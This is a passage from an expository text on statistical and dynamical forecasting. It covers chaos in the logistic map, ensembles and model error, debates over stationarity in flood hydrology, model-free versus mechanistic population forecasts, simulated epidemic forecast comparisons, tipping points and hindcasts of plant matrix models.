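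The combination inherits the noise of the differenced forecast, and its advantage in forecasting growth is limited to short horizons. If the equilibrium has shifted but the underlying growth rate hasn't, the econometric model's errors in forecasting growth shrink as the economy settles at its new level, while the differenced forecast's errors increase because it projects the growth of a few unusual months indefinitely.

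## Deterministic and statistical descriptions of one system

A model is dynamical if it carries a state from one step to the next, and static if it does not. It is deterministic if the same inputs always give one exact output, and statistical if they give a range of possible outputs with probabilities. Forecasters often use "dynamical" and "deterministic" interchangeably, and likewise "static" and "statistical", but all four combinations exist. The town with its 800 young and 200 old people can illustrate each of them.

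| | Deterministic | Statistical |
|---|---|---|
| **Static** | Exactly 2% of the young and 30% of the old need care, so 400 young and 720 old people make 224 cases | Each young person has a 2% chance of needing care and each old person 30%, so the average is 224 and the count usually lies between 199 and 249 |
| **Dynamical** | Exactly 90% of the young survive a step, so 800 young people become 720 old ones | Each young person has a 90% chance of surviving, so the average is 720 and the count usually lies between 703 and 737 |

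In the statistical dynamical model, each step starts from the number drawn in the previous one, say 731, so chance differences carry over. The autoregressive model with its noise term is of the same type. Chance matters less in larger populations. With 8 million young people instead of 800, the typical deviation is about 0.01%, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from not knowing the survival rate.

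The hydrologists Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, argue against a common view that statistical models, unlike deterministic ones, only summarise data and contain no knowledge of causes. In complex systems such as rivers, modellers have to fit both kinds to data, and a statistical model can include the same physical laws as a deterministic one while also giving a probability for each outcome.

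### Chaos in a one-line model

A deterministic model can still be impossible to use for exact long-range forecasts. The standard example is the logistic map, a simple model of an animal population that breeds fast and runs short of food when crowded:

x → 3.7x(1 − x)

Here x is the population as a share of the largest population the habitat could hold. The rule contains no randomness. The table shows two runs, starting from x = 0.400 and x = 0.401.

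| Step | Start at 0.400 | Start at 0.401 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.401 | 0.0010 |
| 1 | 0.888 | 0.889 | 0.0007 |
| 2 | 0.368 | 0.366 | 0.0021 |
| 4 | 0.444 | 0.450 | 0.0055 |
| 6 | 0.293 | 0.286 | 0.0067 |
| 8 | 0.664 | 0.684 | 0.0201 |
| 10 | 0.532 | 0.592 | 0.0599 |
| 12 | 0.269 | 0.351 | 0.0827 |
| 13 | 0.727 | 0.843 | 0.1163 |
| 14 | 0.735 | 0.490 | 0.2452 |

For ten steps, a forecaster could use either run to predict the other. But at step 14, the first run barely moves while the second falls by more than 40%.

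Each step multiplies a small gap by the steepness of the curve at that point, which is the absolute value of 3.7(1 − 2x). This is 0.74 at x = 0.400, so the gap shrinks at first, but 2.87 at x = 0.888, so the gap then nearly triples. The Lyapunov exponent (λ) is the long-run average of the natural logarithm of these factors. If λ is positive and the values stay within bounds, the system is chaotic. For this map λ is about 0.35, so small errors grow on average by a factor of about 1.4 per step and double roughly every two steps.

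The exponent implies a horizon beyond which a single run is useless. If the starting error is e and the largest acceptable error is E, the forecast lasts about

(1/λ) × ln(E/e)

steps. With e = 0.001 and E = 0.2 that is about 15 steps. Measuring the starting population a thousand times more accurately would extend the horizon only to about 35 steps, because each tenfold improvement adds fewer than seven.

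The town's step rule can't produce chaos because it is linear. Chaos requires a non-linear rule, such as one in which crowding reduces the birth rate.

### Why the true model can lose to the average

Once the two runs have parted completely, a run of the true model is like a random draw from the values the series can take. Call the true value X and the forecast Y. Both have the same average and the same standard deviation σ, and at long horizons they are unrelated. The variance of a difference between unrelated quantities is the sum of their variances, so

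variance of (X − Y) = σ² + σ² = 2σ²

and the typical error is √2 × σ, or about 1.41σ. A forecaster who ignores the model and always predicts the average of the series has an error of X minus a constant, whose standard deviation is just σ. The true model therefore does 41% worse than a flat line.

At shorter horizons X and Y are still correlated. If their correlation is ρ, the error variance is 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is smaller than σ² only if ρ is above 0.5. So a forecaster should stop relying on the single run once ρ falls to 0.5, even though the run is still correlated with the truth.

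Hartig and Dormann (2013) make this argument for the same map in *Does “model-free” forecasting really outperform the “true” model?*, as part of a dispute over how to fit chaotic models. In their simulations, forecasts made with the true parameters had a larger long-term error than the average did. They add that the average misrepresents the series in other ways, especially its variability. For example, a conservation agency can't use a flat line at the average to estimate how often the population will drop below 0.3, but a long run of the true model gives the right frequency.

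### Running the model many times

The usual repair is an ensemble, which is a set of runs from slightly different starting states, all consistent with what the forecaster has measured. The forecast is the average of the runs. If N runs have become unrelated to one another and to the truth, their average has a variance of σ²/N, and the variance of the forecast error is

σ²(1 + 1/N)

Once the runs have scattered, the typical error of their average is 1.41σ for one run, 1.05σ for ten and 1.01σ for fifty, where σ is the standard deviation of the series. While the runs stay close together, the ensemble average retains the information in the starting state. As they scatter, it drifts toward the mean of the series, so the forecaster doesn't have to decide when to switch from the model's forecast to the mean. The share of runs below 0.3 also estimates the probability that the population will be below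 0.3.

Forecasting from a set of starting states works only if those states reflect the forecaster's uncertainty, and it doesn't correct errors in the rule. *Rising Above Chaotic Likelihoods* (Du and Smith, 2014) describes a way to recover past starting states of the logistic map very precisely from noisy observations, but the method doesn't easily extend to unknown parameters.

A small error in a deterministic rule can make its probability forecasts misleading. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) imagine a pond of fish whose density follows a slightly altered version of the map 4x(1 − x), while the forecaster uses the unaltered one. From the same starting density, the two rules' results after one week never differ by more than 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. They ran 1,024 nearby starting points under both rules. The two sets of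 runs overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but hardly at all after eight. By then, the forecaster's ensemble gave high probabilities to densities that did not occur and almost none to the one that did.

Under the chaotic map 4x(1 − x), a small gap between two trajectories doubles each week on average, so an error of 0.005 in the first week grows to about 0.04 by week 4 and would reach 0.64 by week 8. The runs start close together and share the same flaw, so they drift in the same direction and their spread does not reveal the growing error.

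Frigg and colleagues repeated the calculation for 2,048 randomly chosen starting distributions. At week 8 the forecaster's probabilities were close to the true ones in only about a quarter of cases, and in almost half they were about as far off as in the first example. They also imagined a casino that sets its odds from the four-week forecasts, when the two sets of runs still looked alike. The gamblers had no information that the casino lacked. In 2,048 trials, most casinos lost their £1,000,000 within a few rounds and none lasted more than 40. Unlike real insurers, these casinos charge no margin, so the example probably overstates how quickly bankruptcy would happen in practice.

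Frigg and colleagues call this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, the sensitivity of chaotic systems to their starting state. They suspect that it is common in non-linear models because many of them lack structural stability, the property that a small change in a model's equations changes its paths only a little. They give a plausibility argument for this but acknowledge that they have no proof.

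Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that a lack of structural stability is a much weaker property than chaos. A system isn't structurally stable if even one of the models close to it behaves differently in kind, however small the resulting errors. The solar system isn't structurally stable, yet astronomers predict it very well. They also argue that a small difference after one step is a poor test of whether two models are alike, since a model altered by a tiny amount of almost any function will pass it. Some altered models will diverge quickly from the original and others will stay close forever, and Nabergall and colleagues see no reason to think that errors in real weather or climate models are like the one in the pond.

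Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reject these criticisms and maintain that model error limits probability forecasts in principle if the model is structurally unstable. The pond example shows that a good ensemble of a nearly correct model can be badly misleading, but neither side has measured how often that happens with real models. A forecaster can test a particular model by checking whether events given a 20% chance happened about 20% of the time. Weather forecasters collect enough cases for that check within months, but someone forecasting a population fifty years ahead may never have enough.

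### A real change or a long swing

The logistic map changes at every step, but over a long run its values keep the same average and the same spread. A process can therefore be stationary even though its values change. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015) illustrate this in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts* with an artificial series of 1,000 values generated by a stationary process. The values depend on one another over long periods, so they can stay above or below their average for a long time. The first 150 include a large rise at time 70 and a smaller drop at time 120, and someone who saw only those values might well mistakenly fit a model with three different averages.

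Persistence of this type makes a record less informative than its length suggests. If each value keeps 80% of the previous value's distance from the average, 150 observations provide about as much information about that average as 17 independent ones would. At 95%, they provide about as much as four.

The forecast depends on which interpretation is right. After a location shift, the series does not return to its old average. In a long swing, the recent average forecasts the near future well, but the series eventually returns to its overall average, so a forecaster who treats the swing as a shift will be wrong at long horizons.

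A series that drifts upward presents the same difficulty. It may be trend-stationary, which means that it fluctuates around a fixed line and shocks fade:

y(t) = a + bt + u(t), with u stationary

Or it may have a unit root, which means that each shock stays in the series permanently:

y(t) = y(t−1) + b + ε(t)

A random walk with drift has a unit root, which means that the equation 1 − φz = 0 has the solution z = 1, because the coefficient φ on y(t−1) is exactly one. Subtracting each value from the next makes this series stationary, whereas a trend-stationary series becomes stationary when the forecaster subtracts the trend line.

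Suppose the line rises by 2 a year and has reached 200, but the latest value is 210. The yearly noise has a standard deviation of 5, and in the trend-stationary case 80% of any distance from the line carries over to the next year. If the forecaster knows these numbers, the forecasts and their typical errors are as follows.

| Years ahead | Trend-stationary: forecast | Typical error | Unit root: forecast | Typical error |
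|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 | 5.0 | 212 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 221 | 8.3 | 230 | 15.8 |
| 100 | 400 | 8.3 | 410 | 50.0 |

The two models' forecasts never differ by more than 10, but their estimated uncertainty differs sixfold a century ahead. The typical forecast error grows with the square root of the horizon if the series has a unit root, but soon stops growing if the series varies around a fixed line. A forecaster who wrongly assumes a fixed line will therefore be far too confident about the distant future.

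A short record rarely shows whether a series returns to a trend line or has a unit root. If the yearly persistence is 0.95 instead of 1, a gap from the line takes about 14 years to halve, so fifty years of data contain only a few complete swings. Past level shifts make the two cases even harder to distinguish, because they can make a series without a unit root look as if it had one.

### Is stationarity dead?

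Hydrologists have argued over this problem for years because engineers must size dams, levees and drains for floods that may come decades later. An engineer might design a levee for a river level that has a 1% chance of being exceeded each year. The chance of at least one such flood over fifty years is about 40%. If the yearly chance has risen to 2%, the fifty-year chance is about 64%, and the levee is too low to give the intended protection.

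In *Stationarity is dead*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) argued that engineers throughout the developed world had relied on the assumption that natural systems vary within an unchanging range. They wrote that human-caused climate change had undermined this assumption, so it should no longer be the default in planning.

Koutsoyiannis and Montanari objected first to how the word "non-stationary" was used. By their definition, a process is non-stationary only if its mean or other statistics change as a definite function of time. They would represent unpredictable wandering with a stationary model that has a wider spread. Before a modeller calls a process non-stationary, they want the function derived from causal reasoning and tested on data not used to build the model. They accept such functions for known changes, such as the growth of a city or a planned dam. For an existing dam,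 they would rather adjust the old flow records to what the flows would have been with the dam in place, and then use a stationary model.

Their practical objection concerns the cost of extra parameters. A model that lets the average change over time can reduce bias, but the forecaster has to estimate the rate of change as well, and that adds variance. A simple case makes the trade-off exact. Take n years of data with independent noise of standard deviation σ and a true slope of b per year. Forecast the average level at a date d years after the middle of the record, either from the plain average or from a fitted line. The mean squared errors of the two estimates are

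- plain average: σ²/n + b²d²
- fitted line: σ²/n + s²d²

where s is the standard error of the estimated slope, equal to σ divided by the square root of n(n² − 1)/12. The line is better only if the true slope b is larger than s, and this holds at every horizon because d appears in both formulas.

With fifty years of data, s is about 0.01σ a year, so the true trend has to add up to about half a standard deviation over the record before fitting it improves the forecast. If there is no trend, the fitted line's estimate of the level fifty years after the record ends has a typical error of 0.74σ, compared with 0.14σ for the plain average. Persistence raises the threshold. If 80% of each deviation survives to the next year, s is about three times as large, and the trend must add up to about one and a half standard deviations. The same trade-off applies to the calendar trends in the dementia forecast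 for England and Wales.

Floods are harder to forecast because engineers care about rare extremes and the forecaster must also choose the form of the change. In *Stationarity is undead* (2015), Serinaldi and Kilsby re-examined three published American cases: Little Sugar Creek in North Carolina, the Red River of the North, and Assunpink Creek in New Jersey. They put confidence intervals around the estimates and considered how subjective the choice of model was. They conclude that a time-varying model may give no practical gain in accuracy when the form of the change comes only from fitting the river's own record, and that a badly chosen one can give physically inconsistent results. Such a model also has to hold for the whole life of the structure being designed. Unless a well-defined cause is known, they recommend a stationary model with realistic uncertainty estimates that include the effect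 of persistence.

Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015), in *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"*, agree that extra parameters increase variance, that most useful models still contain a stationary random part, and that the historical record alone can't identify the effect of climate change on a river. But they would estimate the trend by combining climate theory, models, data and expert judgement. Such outside knowledge can make the error in the slope smaller than s in the formulas above, so a change too small to detect in the record might still be worth including.

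They also stress the opposite mistake. A test that finds no significant trend in a noisy record may have missed one, and the effects of warming will grow over the decades that a dam is in use. They point out a weakness in the critics' advice too. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari recommend keeping a stationary model with larger uncertainty if no credible prediction of the future exists. If that means the spread is wider in the future than in the past, the probabilities change over time, which is non-stationarity by the critics' definition. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari could answer that the spread was always that wide and the records were too short to show it.

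Apart from vocabulary, the disagreement is mainly about how far to trust climate models for a particular river. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis warn that unreliable projections increase the bias as well as the variance. Milly and colleagues reply that reliability is a matter of degree and that flaws in the models don't justify leaving out the process the models describe. They concede that hydrologists have not yet found a suitable replacement for stationarity.

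## Tests on simulated systems where the truth is known

Nobody knows the exact process that produces a river's floods, so when a flood forecast fails, hydrologists can disagree about whether the forecaster chose the wrong model, fitted the right one badly or was unlucky. In a simulation, the researcher writes the rule that governs the system, runs it to produce an artificial history, adds measurement errors, and gives the forecaster only that history. The researcher then judges the forecast by comparing it with the rest of the run.

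The researcher also knows every number in the rule, and so can isolate the cause of a failure. Suppose two forecasters get the same noisy counts of the town's young and old people and the same correct step rule. One must estimate the birth figure from the counts, and the other gets the true figure, 0.5. If only the forecaster who estimates it does badly, the failure comes from the estimation. This comparison is impossible with a real population, because nobody can look up its true birth figure.

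A simulated system changes only in the ways its programmer wrote into it. If the program leaves out migration, ignoring migration does not make a forecast less accurate. A forecasting model whose equations resemble the simulator's also has an advantage that it might not have with a real system.

### The correct model against similar past episodes

Perretti, Munch and Sugihara (2013), in *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data*, simulated noisy histories from four population models, the simplest of which was the logistic map from the previous section. They then fitted to each history the same model that had produced it. These fitted models still forecast less accurately than methods that contain no stated causes. The study also used data from laboratory populations of flour beetles, for which no one knows the true rule.

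The logistic map simulation used the rule 3.7x(1 − x), with a small random disturbance at each step and a typical counting error of about 20%. Perretti and colleagues estimated the mechanistic models' parameters with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which tries a very large number of parameter values and visits each one roughly in proportion to how well the data support it.

The most successful rival was state-space reconstruction, which forecasts from similar episodes in the past. For example, in the logistic run from the previous section that started at 0.400, the population at step 12 is 0.269. The closest earlier value is 0.293, at step 6, which was followed by 0.766. The forecast for step 13 is therefore 0.766, and the true value is 0.727. A longer record would usually contain a closer match and give a better forecast.

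The method needs no formula, so it can follow a curved relation. In the same run, 0.293 was followed by 0.766, 0.532 by 0.921, and 0.913 by 0.293. No straight line passes near all three points, so an ordinary linear autoregressive model would forecast this population badly.

When several species interact, the current count of one species isn't enough to find a similar past episode. A prey population of 100 may be about to grow if predators are scarce, or shrink if they are common. A forecaster can often distinguish these cases from the last few counts, which might show a rise from 60 to 80 to 100 or a fall from 140 to 120 to 100. Floris Takens proved that, in a noise-free system, enough past values of one variable generally identify the state of the whole system, including the species nobody counted.

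*Alternative stable states, nonlinear behavior, and predictability of microbiome dynamics*, a study of laboratory communities of microbes, describes a common version called simplex projection. With three values per episode, the forecaster takes the counts from today, yesterday and the day before, and finds the four closest triples in the record. The forecast is a weighted average of the counts recorded some days after each of those triples. The study used the record from seven replicate communities to forecast an eighth.

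State-space reconstruction, though labeled "model-free", is close to an autoregressive model that uses the record itself instead of fitted weights. It assumes that the system will keep responding to similar states as it did before, and it can't forecast values outside the range of the record because it only averages past values.

Perretti and colleagues found that Markov chain Monte Carlo often gave parameter estimates far from the true values. The correctly specified models therefore forecast badly and led to wrong conclusions about the populations. State-space reconstruction gave the most accurate short-term forecasts, even though it used the time series of only one species or group in systems that had several.

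### Fitting a chaotic model in short pieces

Hartig and Dormann replied that the fitting method was at fault. Perretti and colleagues had fitted one continuous path to the whole series of fifty values. In a chaotic system, tiny disturbances and errors in the starting value soon make even the true model's path depart from the data. Over a long stretch, a stable path near the average of the series fits better, just as a flat line beats the true model in long-range forecasts. The method therefore favoured growth rates below 3.7 that produce a stable population, and overestimated the counting error to account for the remaining ups and downs.

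To fix this, they cut the fifty values into ten pieces of five and gave each piece its own unknown starting value. A path has little time to depart from the data in five steps. The two logistic runs in the previous section were still close together at that point.

Hartig and Dormann simulated 50 histories of 100 steps, fitted the model to the first half of each, and forecast within the second half. They made forecasts with the true parameters, with parameters estimated by the original method, and with parameters estimated from the short pieces. Comparing the three separates the effect of bad estimation from the limits that chaos sets even for a perfect model. The short-piece estimates were almost unbiased, and forecasts made with them were only a little worse than those made with the true parameters. The original method's short-term forecasts were clearly worse. When they varied the true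 growth rate between 3.2 and 3.9, the original method's bias appeared as soon as the population became chaotic, at about 3.57.

The biased estimates gave smaller long-range forecast errors than the true parameters, because predicting a stable population is safer at that range. Choosing between the models by long-range error would therefore have selected the one with the wrong dynamics.

This exchange supports the mechanistic model less firmly than it may seem. Hartig and Dormann compared the fitted mechanistic model's errors with the published errors of the model-free methods, without rerunning those methods on their own data, and concluded that the mechanistic model forecast better in the short term. They tested only the logistic map and expected the result to carry over to the other three models. They also followed the original procedure of starting each forecast from the true population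 size. A forecaster in the field would start from a count that is typically 20% off, and errors in this system double about every two steps, so most of the advantage would be lost unless earlier counts helped to correct the latest one.

Perretti and colleagues responded by shifting the argument from how models are fitted to whether their equations are correct. According to *Why preferring parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?*, they call the gap between a real system and any model of it "the true model myth". Cutting the data into short pieces helps find the right parameters when the model's rule is correct, but outside a simulation the rule is wrong to some degree. The fish pond example in the previous section shows that a slightly wrong rule can ruin forecasts of a chaotic system after a few steps.

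*Why preferring parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?* accepts both of these weaknesses but still recommends models with explicit equations, because a forecaster can check them. The forecaster simulates data from the fitted model and looks for differences from the real record. If the model passes, the forecaster runs more simulations to estimate how large its forecast errors should be. The paper argues that methods such as state-space reconstruction give forecasts of unknown reliability. That seems too strong, because a forecaster can hold back the last part of the record and measure how well the method forecasts it. But this test covers only conditions that resemble the record, and a simulated history can't show how wrong the equations for a real population are.

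### 324 simulated epidemics

In *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026) compared many more models, none of which contained the exact rule that generated the data. They simulated epidemics in a population of a million people with Sweden's age structure, using Covasim, a program that models individual people who meet, infect one another, fall ill and recover.

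To make the epidemics as different as possible, they searched 13 disease parameters for the four that changed the hospital curves most: the time from first symptoms to severe illness, the time to recover without symptoms, the chance of symptoms, and the chance that symptoms become severe. They halved each one, doubled it or left it unchanged, giving 81 combinations. They simulated each combination for 300 days under four patterns of travel and contact: constant, seasonal, interrupted by lockdowns, and copied from a Swedish region during the COVID-19 pandemic. This produced 324 epidemics.

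Every 20 days, 14 models forecast the number of hospital patients 7 and 14 days ahead, using only earlier data. Béchade and colleagues discarded cases with fewer than ten patients, which left 2,549 points at which to compare the models. The models were of three kinds:

- Two exponential regressions, which fit a curve of the form a × e^(b(t − c)), where t is the number of days since the outbreak began. One of them adds data on mobility and new cases. Both are trend lines.
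- Five models that use recent values. ARIMA and two regressions on the last 20 days use only past patient numbers. VAR, the vector autoregression described earlier, forecasts patients, new cases and mobility together. The baseline forecast is the average number of patients over the last seven days.
- Seven mechanistic compartment models, which divide the population into groups such as susceptible, infected, in hospital and recovered, and move people between them.

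None of the 14 is a static regression, so the study compares ways of including time.

The table shows a selection. The rank is the model's average position among the 14 by size of error, rescaled so that 0 means always best and 1 means always worst. The percentage error is the average error as a share of the true number of patients, after dropping each model's worst 5% of forecasts. The letters in SIRH and SEIR stand for the groups in the compartment models.

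| Model | Rank, 7 days | Rank, 14 days | Error, 7 days | Error, 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential regression | 0.34 | 0.33 | 17% | 39% |
| SEIR with mobility data | 0.41 | 0.40 | 21% | 41% |
| SIRH, hospital recovery rate known | 0.43 | 0.40 | 24% | 47% |
| SIRH, both recovery rates known | 0.50 | 0.47 | 27% | 50% |
| SIRH, neither rate known | 0.45 | 0.41 | 33% | 54% |
| VAR | 0.29 | 0.33 | 31% | 110% |
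| ARIMA | 0.37 | 0.43 | 32% | 135% |
| Regression on the last 20 days | 0.50 | 0.60 | 76% | 545% |
| Seven-day average (baseline) | 0.69 | 0.61 | 55% | 100% |

From 7-day to 14-day forecasts, all seven mechanistic models rose in rank, while ARIMA, VAR and the two regressions on recent days fell. The rise in rank alone doesn't show that the mechanistic models were good at longer forecasts, because when four models fall, others must rise, and the baseline rose further than any mechanistic model. The percentage errors are better evidence. They less than doubled for five of the seven mechanistic models, but grew about fourfold for VAR and ARIMA and sevenfold for the regression on the last 20 days.

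A fitted step can go wrong quickly. If patient numbers have been growing by 8% a day and growth stops on the day of the forecast, a model that keeps multiplying by 1.08 is 71% too high after 7 days and 194% too high after 14. In a compartment model, growth does slow, because each new infection leaves fewer people to infect. But it slows only as immunity builds up, so the model still can't predict a lockdown.

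VAR was among the best models by rank, but its average error was 110%, nearly three times that of the exponential regression. Rank depends on how often a model beats the others, while average error depends on how large its errors are. For example, a model that is off by 5% in nine cases and by 1,000% in the tenth has an average error of 104.5%, but in nine of the ten cases it beats a model that is always off by 20%.

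VAR also forecast worse when the epidemic was shrinking. Béchade and colleagues sorted the forecasts by the effective reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. By a score that also accounts for the forecast's range of uncertainty, VAR's average rank at 14 days was 0.13 when that number was between 1.2 and 3, and 0.11 when it was higher. In a shrinking epidemic, with a number between 0.5 and 0.8, VAR's rank was 0.44 and six models did better. Patient numbers are often low at that stage, which probably inflated VAR's percentage error, since a miss of 30 patients is 3% of 1,000 but 300% of 10. By contrast, the SEIR model with mobility data was the best model when the reproduction number was below 0.5, but seven models beat it when the number was between 1.2 and 3.

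VAR also benefited from perfect data. It received each day's new cases without delay, and new cases rise before hospital admissions do. When Béchade and colleagues delayed the data, made them less frequent or added noise to the case counts, VAR's forecasts got worse. The SEIR model was less sensitive to delay, and its forecasts improved when mobility figures arrived less often, down to once every 20 days. Béchade and colleagues suggest that slow trends in mobility are enough to describe the spread of the disease.

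The exponential regression had the lowest percentage error at both horizons, even though its curve can't turn from rising to falling. This limitation may have mattered little because case numbers tend to change by a fairly steady factor over a week or two. But the regression estimated uncertainty poorly. Its ranges were sometimes far too wide, and its rank was only about 0.55 when the score included them.

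Knowing the true recovery rates barely helped the SIRH models. The model that used the true average recovery times, 8 days for ordinary cases and 18 days for severe ones, had slightly lower percentage errors than the one that estimated both, but ranked worse by the size of its error. This is probably because a four-group model only roughly approximates Covasim. In most of the simulated epidemics, people's contacts changed over time, while the SIRH models assumed a constant rate of infection. A wrong recovery rate can partly compensate for this, and fixing the rate at its true value prevents that. For the logistic map, the true parameters gave the best short forecasts because Hartig and Dormann used them in the true rule.

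All of these epidemics were simulated with a model that calculates each time step from explicit causes. This should favour the compartment models, which describe the same process of infection and recovery in a simpler form, especially as the simulation contained no new variants, reporting delays or changes in who gets admitted to hospital. The best compartment model still had a percentage error at least as high as that of a fitted curve. Another compartment model, which combined mobility data with fixed recovery rates, was off by 418% at 14 days. A model of causes also needs future values of its inputs, and Béchade and colleagues supplied these by extending the recent trend in mobility in a straight line.

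They then ran the same models on COVID-19 hospital data from 2020 for Sweden, France, Belgium, the Czech Republic and the United States. The mechanistic models' gain in rank between 7 and 14 days mostly disappeared. At 14 days, only one of the 13 other models, a SIRH model with a fixed recovery rate for ordinary cases, had a lower percentage error than the seven-day average (31% against 38%). The error was 44% for VAR and 49% for the exponential regression. The mechanistic models' advantage at the longer horizon in the simulations may therefore be due in large part to the simulator, although five countries in one pandemic year are a small sample.

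Combining the models worked better. The median of the 14 forecasts had the lowest percentage error on the real data, 14% at 7 days and 27% at 14 days. On the simulated epidemics, an ensemble that adjusted the models' weights as the reproduction number changed did slightly better than the median when the score included uncertainty. The median's error tended to be larger when the 14 forecasts disagreed more, with a correlation of about 0.5.

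### Forecasting past a tipping point

In the simulations described so far, the future mostly resembled something in the past record. A review article, *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*, suggests that process-based models would be preferable, other things being equal, because they may predict better in new conditions. Tipping points, where a small change in conditions moves a system into a different kind of behaviour, are a hard test of that idea because the system's record may never have contained the new behaviour.

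In *Limits to ecological forecasting* (2023), Lapeyrolerie and Boettiger simulated three such transitions. One uses a model of grazing by the ecologist Robert May, in which a population N grows, becomes crowded, and loses members to a consumer:

N(t+1) = N(t) + N(t)(1 − N(t)) − hN(t)²/(0.01 + N(t)²) + noise

Here h is the grazing strength, which starts at 0.15 and rises by 0.000375 at each step. The forecaster gets the first 250 steps and forecasts the next 250.

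Without the noise, the population would settle near 0.82 at first and drift down to about 0.61 by step 250. The upper level disappears once h passes about 0.26, roughly 45 steps into the forecast, and the population then collapses to about 0.04. A straight line through the first 250 steps would predict about 0.4 at step 500. After the collapse, the population recovers only if h falls back below about 0.18, a dependence on the system's history called hysteresis.

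Lapeyrolerie and Boettiger compared six forecasting methods: the true model, with parameters estimated by Markov chain Monte Carlo, an ARIMA model, and four neural networks designed for sequences. Only the true model forecast the simulated system's collapse. Two of the networks roughly repeated the last observed value and missed even the slow decline before the collapse. The true model still required mildly informative starting assumptions about its parameters, because the data came from one small region of the possible states and fit many different parameter values.

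In another scenario, the populations of a parasite and its insect host are steady until a slowly rising food supply sets off growing cycles. Again, only the true model forecast the growing cycles. But most of the machine learning methods scored slightly better than the true model on average over the whole period, by a common measure of probability forecasts. The true model overestimated the size of the cycles at first and scored better than the others only after the cycles had grown. An average score can therefore hide which method forecast the change.

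The networks did much better in the remaining scenario, where h stays fixed at 0.26, just below the critical value, and random shocks eventually push the population down. No method can predict the date of such a collapse, only how likely it is by a given time. The training data here included one collapse from an identical system, and all four networks forecast sharp drops, with scores comparable to the true model's. However, two networks concentrated the drops in too narrow a period. The ARIMA model couldn't represent a jump between two levels.

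Lapeyrolerie and Boettiger treat the true model's result as an upper limit, since no ecologist has the exact equations of a real lake or herd. They also doubt that the networks' success would transfer easily. Records of collapses in other lakes might help forecast a collapse in a lake that hasn't had one, but the other lakes would have different parameters even if the same equations described them all.

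A model that isn't given the causes of a change can sometimes forecast it, even if the model's training record contains no such change. Patel and Ott (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Anticipate Tipping Points and Extrapolate to Post-Tipping Dynamics*, used reservoir computing, in which a large random network stays fixed and only the weights on its outputs are fitted, by linear regression. The trained network steps forward in time like any other dynamical model. In earlier work they had also given the network the changing parameter that drives the system towards its tipping point. In this study they replaced that parameter with a clock, a number that rises linearly with time. The clock lets the step rule change over time, much as a calendar trend changes the rates in a population forecast.

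Their main test was the Lorenz system, three equations from a simplified model of rising and sinking air. The parameter ρ drifts upward, and at about 166 the system changes from a regular cycle to chaos. They also tested the Ikeda map, a chaotic model from optics, and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes irregular waves. The noise in the table disturbs the system itself, rather than the measurements of it.

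| System | Record before the forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | Regular cycle, ρ rises from 154 to 162, no noise | Chaos begins somewhat late, then behaves correctly |
| Lorenz | Regular cycle, ρ rises from 165.5 to 165.6, no noise | Chaos never begins |
| Lorenz | Same small rise, with noise | Chaos begins and behaves correctly |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | Regular waves, no noise | A change occurs, but to the wrong behaviour |
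| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | Regular waves, slight noise | The change and the later behaviour are about right |
| Ikeda | Small fluctuations with rare large bursts caused by noise | Large bursts become common, as in the true system |
| Ikeda | Too little noise to cause bursts | Later behaviour not reliably correct |

The network could forecast beyond the record if the record included states around the system's regular cycle. A large drift in ρ shifted the cycle, which provided information about how the system responds. When the drift was small, random shocks provided similar information by pushing the system off its cycle and letting it return. A calm record with little drift contained neither kind of information, even though the system was much closer to its tipping point.

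Using the clock also requires assuming that whatever has been changing will keep changing in a similar way, as it did in these tests. If ρ had stopped rising at the moment of the forecast, the same network would presumably have predicted a transition that did not happen.

Patel and Ott also tried a transition with hysteresis in the Lorenz system, in which the state sits at a slowly drifting point of rest and then jumps into chaos. The network alone failed. They suspect that records from before a tipping point will usually be enough only if the transition has no hysteresis. The neural networks' failure on May's grazing model fits that idea, although those networks were of a different type. Patel and Ott then combined their network with equations for the system that were too inaccurate to make useful predictions alone, and the hybrid predicted both the jump and the behaviour after it.

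## Tests against the later history of plant and animal populations

Ecologists don't know the true model of a plant or animal population, so they can only test a fitted model by checking its forecasts against later counts. They often do this in a hindcast, where the later counts already exist.

A hindcast is a stricter test than checking a model's fit to the data used to build it, because fitting also adjusts the model to random noise in those data. Suppose a regression has p fitted parameters, n observations and noise with variance σ². Its mean squared error averages σ²(1 − p/n) on the observations used for fitting and σ²(1 + p/n) on new observations with the same inputs. With five parameters and 20 observations, the error rises by two thirds, from 0.75σ² to 1.25σ², even though the system has not changed.

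A hindcast also tests a model against whatever changed between the earlier and later periods, which a good fit to the earlier period can't do. It can still be too lenient if the forecaster feeds in the weather that later occurred, because it then tests the model's rule but not the forecaster's ability to predict the weather.

### Fixed rates in 82 plant populations

Botanists often forecast plant populations with a stage-based matrix. It works like the town's step rule, but it sorts plants by stage, such as seedling or flowering plant, instead of by age. They mark individual plants and return each year to record which have survived, grown or reproduced.

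McEachern, Crone and colleagues (2013), in *Ability of matrix models to explain the past and predict the future*, built matrix models for 82 populations of 20 species on three continents and compared the forecasts with population sizes observed at least five years later. Only 40% of the observed sizes fell within the forecasts' 95% limits, which should contain the true number 95 times in 100.

The same models described the monitoring years well. Populations with a higher calculated growth rate grew more in those years. McEachern and colleagues then looked for factors associated with the bad forecasts. Forecasts were no better with more marked plants or more years of data, so small samples don't seem to be the main problem. Density dependence, the effect of a population's own density on its growth, was positive in some cases and negative in others, but it was not associated with forecast error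 either. Forecast error was associated with environmental differences between the monitoring years and the forecast years.

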